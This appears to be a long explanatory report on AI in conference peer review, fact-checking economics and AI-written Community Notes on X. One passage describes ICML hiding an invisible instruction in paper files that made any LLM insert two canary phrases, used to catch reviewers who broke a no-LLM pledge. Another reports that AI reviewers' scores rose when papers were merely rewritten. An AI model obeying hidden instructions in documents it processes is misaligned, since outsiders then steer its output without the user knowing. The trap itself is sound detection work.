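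Pangram's EditLens model sorts text into five classes: fully human-written, three degrees of AI editing, and fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram's ordinary detector labelled 199 of the papers, about 1%, as fully AI-written. That count is too low because ICLR had already removed some AI-written papers.

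Pangram sells these detectors and benefits if people believe that AI-written reviews are common and that its software can find them. But Emi tested EditLens on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which people had almost certainly written without a chatbot. EditLens wrongly labelled about one in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI, one in 5,000 as moderately edited, one in 10,000 as heavily edited and none as fully AI-generated.

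The true error rate could be above zero even though the test found no errors. If the test had covered 10,000 reviews, for example, it could plausibly have found none at a true rate of up to about three in 10,000. The table shows how many false accusations to expect at different error rates if people had written all 75,800 reviews.

| Share of human-written reviews wrongly labelled | Expected false accusations | As a share of the 15,899 labelled reviews |
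|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 76 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 758 | 4.8% |

The real numbers of false positives would be about a fifth lower, because a detector can wrongly flag only reviews that people wrote themselves. Even the highest false positive rate would hardly change the estimate that a fifth of the reviews were AI-written. But it would matter a great deal to a conference that wanted to punish individual reviewers, because hundreds of those flagged would be innocent.

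### What a second detector found

The test on old reviews leaves out the hardest cases, which are human-written reviews polished by an LLM. Many reviewers now write their own assessment and ask an LLM to improve the English, but ICLR collected its 2022 reviews before ChatGPT was released. The test therefore can't show whether EditLens mistakes polished reviews for fully AI-written ones.

Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, built a detector for this purpose. It has several models review the same paper and compares their points with those in the suspect review. Models tend to raise the same points as one another, while people raise more unusual ones, and polishing the wording of a person's review doesn't change its points. The researchers ran both detectors on the reviews of about 600 papers from ICLR 2026.

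| Label | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-written | 24% | 5% |
| Written by a person and edited with AI | 32% | 61% |
| Written by a person alone | 44% | 34% |

Nobody knows how these reviews were actually written, and Sem-Detect also makes mistakes. It errs toward not labelling reviews as fully AI-written, and in tests it identified only about two-thirds of those that came from models it hadn't been trained on. Correcting for that would raise its estimate from 5% to 7% or 8%, still far below 24%. It also labelled 35% of purely human reviews in tests as AI-edited. Correcting for that error suggests that people may have written as many as half of the ICLR reviews without AI, which is close to EditLens's figure. The detectors therefore give roughly similar estimates of how many reviewers used AI at all, but different estimates of how many had it write the whole review.

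Some evidence supports Pangram on polished text. The organisers of one part of NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, took extracts from ten old papers and had a model proofread, copy-edit, restructure or translate them. NeurIPS (2026) reports that Pangram's ordinary detector flagged none of these versions but did flag passages the model had written itself. The test was small, however, and did not cover EditLens, which is a different model from the ordinary detector.

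*Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) used another detector, which classed a larger share of ICLR reviews as AI-written each year from 2022 to 2025. The upward trend is therefore much more certain than the 21% figure, which is probably best treated as a high estimate.

### What ICLR allowed and what it punished

Some of the 15,899 reviews may not have broken any rules, because ICLR let reviewers use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. It didn't ban generating a whole review, but warned that doing so could break its code of ethics if the review contained falsehoods or the reviewer exposed a confidential paper by giving it to an outside service.

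As complaints spread in November 2025, ICLR announced that people who posted very poor reviews with false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. It said it would use AI detectors only to help area chairs decide which reviews to check. The organisers then ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had labelled as entirely AI-written. They could take this into account when reporting low-quality reviews.

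Using two detectors should protect many innocent reviewers. If each wrongly labelled one human review in 100, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would mislabel the same one only once in 10,000 reviews. That would cut the expected false accusations from 758 to about eight. But both could easily make the same mistake about a heavily polished review, which is another reason to leave the judgement to a person.

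It also gave area chairs more to do while they were dealing with a leak. Someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the site that hosts the reviews, and published the names of many authors and reviewers. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The organisers froze the discussions, restored the original scores and gave every paper a new area chair, who had to work out how the discussion would probably have ended.

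ICLR says it will remove reviewers from its pool if area chairs repeatedly flagged their work as poor. Its account of the process doesn't include the number of reviewers affected, so outsiders can't tell whether the penalty is likely to deter anyone.

### Stricter rules later in 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) asked reviewers to choose between not using LLMs at all and using them to understand papers and polish their reviews. Authors could insist on reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs.

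*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML enforced the ban. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the file, invisible to human readers, telling any LLM to include both phrases in its review. If both appeared in a review, somebody had almost certainly given the file to a model.

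This caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the reviewer responsible for each had broken the agreement. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of having wrongly flagged even one review at one in 10,000. If a detector instead had a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging each human-written review, it would almost certainly accuse at least one innocent person across 75,800 such reviews.

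The 795 reviews were about 1% of ICML's total, which doesn't contradict Pangram's 21% for ICLR. Only some of ICML's reviewers had accepted the ban, and the trap became public early in the review period. It caught people who pasted a paper into a chatbot and copied its answer without noticing two odd phrases. Anyone who reworded the answer could have avoided detection.

NeurIPS used a detector on submitted papers instead of reviews. Its 2026 track for position papers allowed AI only for light editing, on the grounds that AI-written text leaves reviewers with the work of verifying it. The organisers rejected 178 of about 970 submissions based on Pangram's scores and some supporting evidence. For another 123, they asked the authors to prove that they had done the intellectual work, for example by showing earlier drafts.

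Those decisions depended on the length of the chunks Pangram used to classify a paper. It flagged at least nine-tenths of the chunks in 42.7% of the papers with its usual chunks of 250 to 350 words, but in only 12.7% with chunks of about 100 words. NeurIPS used the shorter chunks because Pangram can flag a long chunk even if a person wrote part of it. This choice protects authors, but the results also show how much the percentage of papers labeled "AI-written" depends on chunk length.

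ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* will require 2027 reviewers who use an LLM to submit their original assessment and their exchanges with the model. Organisers can then check whether the opinions in a review are the reviewer's own. Reviewers who obey the rule lose most of the time they would have saved by generating a review. A dishonest reviewer could generate the original assessment too. ICLR forbids this but would have to detect it.

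### Are the AI-written reviews worse?

Some ICLR 2026 reviews are clearly AI-written. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* collects examples that circulated at the time. In one, a reviewer complained about empty space in a paper, probably because the model had failed to read the figures. In another, authors withdrew their paper after a reviewer claimed that it lacked information it contained.

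Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, used Pangram's labels to compare how well the scores in human and AI reviews matched ICLR's final decisions on 8,015 papers that had at least one review of each kind. For a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score ranks the accepted paper higher about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score.

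This evidence is weaker than it looks. Area chairs read the scores before deciding, and ICLR had warned them about reviews that seemed AI-written, so they may have given those reviews less weight. Most papers also had more human reviews than AI-written ones, and an average of three scores varies less than a single score.

Baumann and colleagues also had two AI systems, using models from OpenAI and Anthropic, review 60 of the papers. The two systems' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other, compared with 0.14 between human reviewers' scores. The researchers see this as a loss of diversity, because a second reviewer is useful mainly for noticing what the first one missed. The systems also asked the same generic questions about many papers, which supports the researchers' view.

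But in this small sample, the correlation between AI and human scores was 0.15, about the same as between two humans. This similarity mostly reflects how little human reviewers agree with each other. The AI scores were much higher, averaging 7.3 and 6.1 for the two systems, compared with 4.3 for people. Emi also found that scores rose with the amount of AI in a review, so a paper could gain or lose depending on whether its reviewers wrote their own reviews.

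AI reviewers are also easy to manipulate. When Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite papers without doing any new research, the AI reviewers' scores went up. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, July 2026) reported that the problem affects tools meant to vet research. The problem would become more serious if conferences relied on such scores, because authors could keep rewriting a paper until a similar model gave it a high score.

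### Official AI reviews at AAAI

AAAI gave AI reviews a fairer trial at its 2026 conference, where each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews included no scores and did not replace any human reviewers. The system produced all of them in less than a day for under $1 a paper, while six hours of an American academic's time would cost about $415.

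Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors (by 0.67 points) and raising points that the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). They were rated worse for exaggerating minor problems (0.38) and for making technical errors of their own (0.22).

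Respondents volunteered and knew which reviews were AI-written. Authors gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews but 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, so some of the difference may come from who answered. Committee members also preferred the AI reviews overall, but less strongly than authors did. About 47% of them said the AI review had found problems that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had missed something a person would probably have noticed. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

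The reviews that Pangram flagged at ICLR were probably not as good as AAAI's. AAAI's system worked in stages, ran code to test calculations, searched the literature and criticised its own draft. Its designers chose this approach because simply asking a model for a review gave poor results, and a hurried reviewer with a chatbot may well do only that. An author who wants an AI review can also buy one for a dollar before submitting, so a reviewer who secretly supplies another adds very little.

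### A model that comments on people's drafts

At ICLR 2025, organisers used a language model to help human reviewers improve their reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of the system covering nearly 45,000 reviews. About an hour after a reviewer in the treatment group posted a review, the system could send them private comments on it. These were requests for detail on vague criticisms, pointers to parts of the paper that might answer a question, and objections to rude remarks. The system cost about 50 cents a review.

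Reviewers changed 27% of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, compared with 9% of reviews in the control group. Being selected for comments added an average of 14 words to a review. Authors' replies and reviewers' answers to them were each about 6% longer. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

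Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. The sample included only reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, and people tend to judge longer reviews more favourably. The trial is therefore good evidence that comments make some reviewers write more, but weaker evidence that the reviews improve. It doesn't show that conferences make better decisions as a result.

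This use of AI still leaves the reading to a person, and it adds to the checking rather than replacing it. NeurIPS is now testing a more ambitious version. For its 2026 conference, it planned to randomly assign volunteers to review alone, with free use of an LLM, or with a more structured form of help. Area chairs would then rate the reviews without knowing which method each reviewer had used.

### References that nobody looked up

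Human reviewers miss errors too, and invented references are one of the few kinds that can be counted. The detection company GPTZero checked 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and confirmed at least 100 references to works that don't exist. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) puts the number of affected papers at 53, about 1% of the total, while The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* gives 51. At least three reviewers had read each paper. GPTZero sells the software that found the references, but anyone can check one by searching for the cited title.

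Researchers have found invented references at other conferences too, and the problem is growing. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three major language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that the number of invented references at a computing education conference rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

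Software can find suspect references with little effort, but people still have to confirm them. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed only 30 of the 464 references that its search turned up. ICLR ran a similar check on its 2026 submissions, and the software wrongly flagged real papers cited under translated titles. The organisers rejected a flagged submission only after at least three people had looked at it.

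An invented reference suggests that the authors didn't check their own text, but it doesn't prove that the research is wrong or that the reviewers were lazy. Conferences ask reviewers to judge methods and results, and few would search for every title in a bibliography. Checking whether 50 references support the claims they're cited for would take more than eight hours at ten minutes each, and reviewers report spending six hours on the whole review.

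## Professional fact-checkers' funding and workload

Professional fact-checkers are paid to look things up, unlike conference reviewers, so how much they can check depends mainly on who pays them. In 2025 many of them lost income just as AI-made images and videos were taking up more of their time. The best-documented losses of income had causes other than AI.

### From a claim to a verdict

A fact-checker takes one claim, such as a figure in a minister's speech or a video on Facebook, tells readers whether it is true, and explains the evidence. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute, an American journalism non-profit, requires its members to document their sources well enough for others to repeat the work.

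Fact-checkers rarely publish timesheets, so the hours in this table are invented. They compare a misleading statistic with an AI-made video.

| Stage | What the checker does | Statistic | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Compares claims by reach, possible harm and whether evidence could settle them | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tracing | Finds the original version and asks its author for a source | 1.5 | 1 |
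| Finding evidence | Reads data and calls experts, or examines the footage and confirms the place and date | 5 | 1 |
| Writing | Explains the verdict and links to the evidence | 2 | 1 |
| Editing | A second person repeats the main steps | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total hours | | 10 | 4 |

The video takes less time to check here because it contains visible mistakes. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, identified one fake partly by its badly drawn St George's Crosses. Such mistakes are getting rarer. In *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, Jacobson (2026) quotes a cybersecurity adviser who thinks AI fakes are already undetectable. A checker who can't see a flaw in the picture has to find out where it came from, which could take as long as checking a statistic.

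Some organisations keep working on a claim after they publish a check of it. Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* (2026) says that politicians, broadcasters, newspapers and others corrected or clarified 74 claims that year. After Full Fact investigated whether Britain has the world's 12th largest "female health gap", the libraries of both houses of Parliament, the Scottish government, the *Lancet* and the *BMJ* issued corrections. Checking one widely copied figure can therefore do more good than checking dozens of separate posts.

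### What one check costs

Dividing an average budget by an average output gives a rough cost per check. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) is an EU-funded body with a network of fact-checkers. Its *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) reports that 35 members of the network in the EU and Norway published 1,525 fact-checks in September 2026. That is about 44 each, or 523 a year at that rate.

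The best source on budgets is the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries. It reports budgets in bands: about 37% of the organisations had $100,000 or less, 38% had between $100,000 and $500,000, 8.5% had between $500,000 and $1 million, and 17% had more. If each organisation's budget were in the middle of its band, and those in the top band had exactly $1 million, the average would be about $360,000, or about $690 for each of 523 checks. If the top band averaged $2 million instead, a check would cost about $1,020.

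The true figure could easily lie outside that range. European organisations probably have larger budgets than the worldwide average, and one with a budget of $1 million and average output would spend about $1,900 per check. But the budgets also pay for other work, such as the media literacy programmes that two-thirds of the organisations run. The same method gives about 40 hours of staff time per check, but that includes time spent by managers, fundraisers and people who make videos.

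### Less money and larger audiences

The survey results changed sharply from the previous year. The 2024 figures below come from the 2025 survey report and from the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2024* (2025).

| Share of organisations, unless stated | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue fell | 15.6% | 45.3% |
| Cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |
| Added full-time staff | 42.6% | 23.4% |
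| Took part in Meta's fact-checking programme | 61.4% | 56.2% |
| Meta's average share of revenue | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| Grants' average share of revenue | 45.3% | 46.2% |

Of the fact-checkers surveyed, 67.2% described their finances as vulnerable and 8.8% said they were in crisis. Yet 62% reported a larger audience than the year before.

Grants became the largest source of income because Meta's share fell, but that fall is less certain than it looks because the average shares for all sources, which should total 100%, total about 128% for 2025 and 172% for 2024. Perhaps some of the averages excluded organisations that received nothing from a source. The two surveys also asked organisations in Meta's programme to choose a band for Meta's share of their revenue. Based on the middle of each band, Meta supplied about half of their revenue in both years. Fewer organisations received money from Meta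 in 2025, but those that did seem to have depended on it almost as much as before.

The Duke Reporters' Lab has tracked fact-checkers since 2014, counting projects but not their funding. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) reports that 10 projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped publishing, the first time closures had outnumbered openings by three to one. The lab counted 437 active projects on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 but still more than twice as many as in 2016. The survey that the IFCN sent in February 2026 went to organisations that were still members, so it will have missed most of the closures.

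### Meta, Washington and other causes

Meta pays fact-checkers to rate posts on its platforms. In January 2025 it announced it would end this programme in the United States, and many organisations elsewhere expected to lose their contracts too. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, stopped publishing after it lost its income from Meta and TikTok.

The US government then closed most of USAID, its foreign aid agency, which had supported news organisations in many poorer countries. Both decisions hurt Dulamkhorloo Baatar, who founded the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center. Meta had been the centre's main source of income, and USAID was a major supporter of another journalism organisation that Baatar runs (Francisco, 2026, *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts*).

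These causes overlap with political pressure. Angie Drobnic Holan, the IFCN's director, said at the same event that American politicians had pressed technology companies to spend less on fact-checking. In the survey, 29.2% of organisations reported pressure or interference from governments, and 20.4% faced lawsuits over their journalism, up from 16.4%.

Lost contracts with technology companies can't explain all of the fall in revenue. Only 18.2% of organisations said they had lost such a contract in 2025, and another 8% weren't sure. Even if all of them lost revenue as a result, that leaves about two-fifths of the organisations with falling revenue, which must have lost grants or other income, or received less under contracts they kept. Some closures had local causes. *The Washington Post* dropped its Fact Checker column after its writer, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout. The number of projects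 had already stopped growing quickly in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year.

More losses may follow. Meta's programme was still running in many countries in mid-2026, but by September the company was testing crowd-written notes in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

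### What search summaries can take away

In a speech that Poynter (2026) published, Holan said that fact-checkers' business models had been "undercut by AI-generated summaries and monopolistic platforms", but she gave no traffic figures. Fact-checkers probably lose some visits to AI Overviews, as Wikipedia does, but they earn little from visits. In the 2025 survey, advertising supplied an average of 6.2% of revenue, and donations and memberships supplied 4.8%. If losing readers cut that money by a third, a typical organisation would lose less than 4% of its income. Organisations in Meta's programme would lose half of their income if Meta stopped funding them.

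Website visits could have fallen even as audiences grew, since much of the growth seems to have come from short videos on social media. In 2025, Full Fact reached about 4 million people through its website and more than 19 million on social media.

Fact-checkers also give their work to AI companies for almost nothing. Only 14.6% of the surveyed organisations block AI crawlers, and 2.9% have a formal agreement with an AI company. Nearly all of them publish without a paywall, because corrections do little good if few people can read them.

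At the conference Jacobson attended, the media executive Peter Erdelyi argued that fact-checks, as public goods, are hard to fund now that grants are scarcer. Of 20 organisations Erdelyi had studied, only two or three were funded by donations alone. He suggested selling related services, such as monitoring false claims for insurers or writing a guide for pharmacists whose customers have read bad advice. Baatar's centre has worked with the Mongolian police on scams. Such work can keep an organisation open, but it also directs staff towards falsehoods that cost a paying customer money, rather than claims that nobody has an obvious commercial reason to pay to check, such as a minister's claim about hospital waiting lists.

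### Has AI multiplied falsehood?

Every month EDMO asks its members how many of their fact-checks concerned content made or altered with AI. EDMO said in an interview with the EESC, an EU advisory body, that its network had 55 organisations. Between 32 and 35 of them answered in most of the months discussed here.

| Month | Fact-checks | Concerning AI-made content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1,486 | 205 | 14% |
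| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| February 2026 | 1,253 | 211 | 17% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

EDMO (2025) reported a record share in November, and EDMO (2026) reported another in December. The share appears to have peaked at about 20% in January, based on EDMO's *Disinformation uses the Olympics to spread anti-Ukrainian false news* (2026), which put February three points lower. It hasn't returned to that level, even though image and video generators kept improving through 2026.

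Full Fact saw an even faster rise. It had predicted that AI would play a relatively small part in misinformation in 2025, but the number of its checks with suspected AI involvement rose from four in November 2024 to at least 27 in October 2025. Its editor warned in *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) that this was not a rigorous count. Full Fact published about 54 checks in an average month that year, so 27 would be half of them. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) put the share of AI-generated falsehoods at nearly a quarter. Either October 2025 was an unusual month or the two figures count different things.

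Agência Brasil (2026) reports that the Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa studied 1,294 fact-checks and found that 81.2% of the AI cases dated from January 2024 or later. This is unsurprising because few people had AI tools before then.

All these numbers count only the claims that fact-checkers chose to check, and staff time limits how many they can check. If the number of false claims tripled and the proportion made by AI stayed the same, EDMO's table could look unchanged. Total output has gone down, from 1,760 checks by 33 organisations in May 2025 (EDMO, 2025) to 1,558 by 32 organisations a year later (EDMO, 2026), or from 53 each to 49. Checks of AI-made content have therefore replaced other checks.

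The examples in EDMO's reports are also mostly pictures and videos. A false post written by a language model looks like any other, and a checker can refute it without asking who or what wrote it. The counts are therefore poor evidence about text written by language models.

In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI were overblown. They wrote that people could already find far more misinformation than they wanted, and that most of it was consumed by a small minority who looked for it because it suited their views. By this argument, demand limits how much misinformation people consume, so most of any added supply goes unread.

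If someone who would once have posted an old photograph with a false caption now generates a new one, AI has changed the method without adding a falsehood. Some of the later evidence fits this pattern. The monthly share of AI-made content has moved with the news. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) attributes June's four-point rise mainly to a craze for fake videos of football fans. Older methods also still work. Full Fact warns in its 2026 report that misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026). The German broadcaster DW found that simple edits of real footage misled people as effectively as AI did, according to a summary by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2025).

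But the demand argument is weaker on social media, where people see many things they never looked for. In September 2026, AI-made videos of floods in Nepal and Tibet were among the most widespread false stories in Europe, and EDMO thinks people probably shared them to make money. A video that earns only a dollar is worth making if it takes a minute rather than a day. Supply may also matter in another way. When the share of AI-made content fell in April 2026, EDMO (2026) suggested two reasons: a lack of major crises and the closure of Sora, OpenAI's video app. Both happened at the same time, so we can't tell from the fall which mattered more.

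Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster, collected 112 examples of AI-made falsehoods from January 2025 to March 2026 that people in Britain had seen tens of millions of times. Nobody has measured how many falsehoods the same people would have seen without AI, so the claim that AI has multiplied falsehood is unproven. There is good evidence, however, that AI has taken up a good part of fact-checkers' time.

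### Which claims deserve a check

EDMO's 35 organisations together publish about 51 fact-checks a day, or roughly one for every 200 articles the pro-Russian Pravda network publishes. Most of those articles have very few readers, and checking one could draw attention to it. Choosing which claims to ignore is a checker's most important decision when false claims cost almost nothing to make.

Counting views is the easiest way to choose which claims to check, but it can mislead. Suppose 2 million people watch a fake video of a flood and none of them act on it, while 50,000 read that a common heart medicine is dangerous and one in 1,000 of them stops taking it. The medicine claim puts 50 people at risk. It may also take more than twice as long to check, so an organisation that wants to publish as many checks as possible will choose the video.

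Full Fact and the University of Westminster rated 94 of their 112 examples of AI-made content as substantively misleading, but judged that only 46 (41%) had a substantive potential for specific consequences such as violence, damage to health or financial loss. The other 66 had little or none. The examples are not a representative sample, but if the same proportions held for Full Fact's own work, about one in seven of all its checks would concern AI-made content with little or no potential for harm.

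Those checks still have some value, because a harmless fake can lead people to doubt real footage, and harm is hard to predict while a claim is spreading. But the fact that a claim is machine-made seems a poor reason to choose it for checking.

Funders also influence what organisations choose to check. Meta pays for checks of posts on its own platforms, so its departure gives organisations less reason to focus on viral posts. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of surveyed organisations that focused mostly on non-political online falsehoods fell from 31.4% to 24.1%, while the share that focused mostly on politics rose from 11% to 19%. Organisations were not asked why their focus had changed. They also covered fewer subjects, and the share that checked claims about climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5%.

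### Where AI helps fact-checkers

By the end of 2025, 53.3% of the surveyed organisations had built AI into their work. Only 5.1% didn't use it at all, down from 20% a year earlier. The organisations used it mostly for research (77.4%) and translation (55.5%), and less for writing or editing (30.7%).

Full Fact makes some of the best-known fact-checking tools, which 29 organisations in 14 countries used in 2025. Full Fact's *Report 2025* (2025) explains that these tools monitor public debate so that small teams can find the most harmful claims. The charity and the Spanish fact-checker Maldita are also building a system, with more than 40 organisations taking part, that looks for groups of related claims across Europe. The aim is to warn people about a story before it spreads widely ("prebunking"). One warning can cover a hundred versions of a claim that fact-checkers would not have time to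 check separately.

Translation helps because false stories cross borders slowly enough for checkers to catch up. In June 2026 a claim circulated in Germany that Angela Merkel had admitted letting in migrants to hold back the far right. In September a very similar claim appeared in Hungary. A tool that matched the two claims and translated the German check would let a Hungarian checker start with most of the evidence. The share of fact-checkers who collaborate with another organisation at least monthly has already risen from 35.3% to 58.4%.

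Neither the IFCN nor Full Fact reports how many hours these tools save. In the hypothetical ten-hour check of a statistic, choosing and tracing the claim takes two hours, so software that cut this to half an hour would save 15% of the total. Halving the five hours spent on evidence would save 25%, but a mistake at that stage could produce a wrong verdict. Matching a claim to an existing check, as in the Merkel case, might save most of the time spent on both stages.

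Fact-checkers also need funding for AI tools. Nearly half of the organisations (48.9%) named high costs as an obstacle to using AI, and 36.5% named poor support for languages other than English. Full Fact says a company that had been one of its biggest funders for three years, and had helped it build its AI tools, abruptly changed course. Few fact-checkers expect AI to play the leading role in their work within three years, and the share who do fell from 12.9% in the 2024 survey to 5.8% in the next one.

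## Community Notes and the use of AI to check claims

Professional fact-checkers can check only a small share of false claims, so some platforms now rely on their users to write corrections. The best-known such system is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. AI systems have been writing notes there since September 2025, which makes it a good test of whether checking claims can become as easy as writing them. AI has made corrections easier to draft, but people still decide which ones to publish, and most drafts never get enough of their attention.

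### How X decides which notes to show

Twitter, now X, started Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note with sources, and other contributors rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Contributors must have a verified phone number, a clean record and at least six months on X, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). X shows the note to everyone only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

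A simple vote would let any large group publish whatever it agreed with. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper by Twitter staff, describe the scoring model that replaced voting:

predicted rating = overall average + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. The rater term measures how generous a person's ratings usually are. The model estimates each person's viewpoint only from past ratings, giving similar numbers to people who tend to rate the same notes alike. On X, these numbers correspond closely to left and right in politics.

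The software then looks for the values that best reproduce the ratings. If one side likes a note and the other doesn't, the two viewpoints explain the pattern. The note term captures the approval that viewpoints and generosity can't explain, and X shows the note if this term is at least 0.40.

X publishes its code and data. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) confirms that the main model still uses this formula and threshold. The note's viewpoint score must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5. X has added other conditions and a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

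In an invented example, the overall average is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and each has a viewpoint of −1 or +1. Two notes each receive ten ratings, nine helpful and one unhelpful.

| | Raters at −1 | Raters at +1 | Note viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 9 helpful | 1 unhelpful | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Note B | 5 helpful | 4 helpful, 1 unhelpful | −0.1 | 0.5 |

For note A, the model predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for the first group and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for the second, which matches the ratings exactly. A vote would treat the two notes alike, but only note B's term is above 0.40.

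X still wouldn't show note B after ten ratings. To avoid publishing notes based on too few ratings, the model pulls every note term towards zero, as if about nine more raters had found no helpfulness in the note. By Laprevotte's formula, this multiplies the term by *k*/(*k* + 8.97), where *k* is the number of ratings, so note B's 0.5 becomes 0.26. The table applies the same formula to other notes.

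| Note term before the adjustment | Ratings needed to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 0.76 | 10 |
| 0.60 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 72 |

Agreement between opponents is a good defence against one-sided notes, but both sides can share a mistake, and a correct note can fail because one side rejects the evidence. The second problem matters most for subjects such as election fraud. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, supports the programme but warns that "consensus has its limits".

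### Few notes appear, and many appear late

X published 10.7% of the notes that people and AI systems wrote between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256). Laprevotte also cites earlier research which found that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never showed one. Published notes appeared an average of 26 hours after the post.

Notes reduce sharing once they are visible. In Twitter's own experiment, people randomly chosen to see notes on posts were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet those posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by the team that runs the programme at X, cites a later study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

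The delay removes much of this benefit. If a post would have received 80 of its 100 reposts before the note appeared, cutting the remaining 20 by 46% prevents only about nine. That may be why a study of the programme's gradual introduction, also cited by Laprevotte, found only a limited reduction in engagement with misinformation overall.

Accuracy seems to be less of a problem, at least on medical subjects. Miller and colleagues cite a study that judged 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. But raters had already approved those notes, so the result is weak evidence about the nine-tenths of notes that X doesn't show.

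Meta adopted a version of X's system when it stopped paying fact-checkers in the United States. It publishes about 6% of proposed notes, according to Laprevotte. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found notes on just 3% of the Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. That share is very low, although one website's choice of posts isn't a representative sample.

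Volunteers also rely on the professional fact-checkers they are supposed to replace. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, sorted the links in notes by type of source. According to Miller and colleagues' summary, notes about already documented false stories were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. A volunteer who cites a fact-check can write the note in minutes because the fact-checker has already spent hours on the claim.

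### AI systems as note writers

In June 2025, Li, De and colleagues, a group that included X staff, proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that both people and language models write notes, but only people rate them. They expected humans and models to bring different strengths to the writing, and wanted to train the models on people's ratings. X admitted its first AI writer that September.

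Anyone can apply to run an AI system that writes Community Notes. The system first writes 50 trial notes, and X checks that at least 95% have links that open, that almost none are abusive, and that enough resemble notes raters have liked. After that, X sets the system's daily limit by subtracting the notes raters found unhelpful from those they found helpful and dividing by the total. A result of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

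AI's share of the notes then grew quickly. The first row below comes from R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, except for the share of published notes, which is calculated from its figures. The second row comes from Miller and colleagues and covers only X's own system, the Community Writer.

| Period | AI writers counted | Share of proposed notes | Share of published notes |
|---|---|---|---|
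| September 2025–March 2026 | All 24 active accounts | 7.4% | 14% |
| June 2026 | X's Community Writer | 41% | 52% |

Outsiders can still run AI writers, but in October 2026 DiResta reported that the six dominant ones all belonged to X. X therefore writes about half of the published corrections to posts it hosts, though it doesn't rate those corrections.

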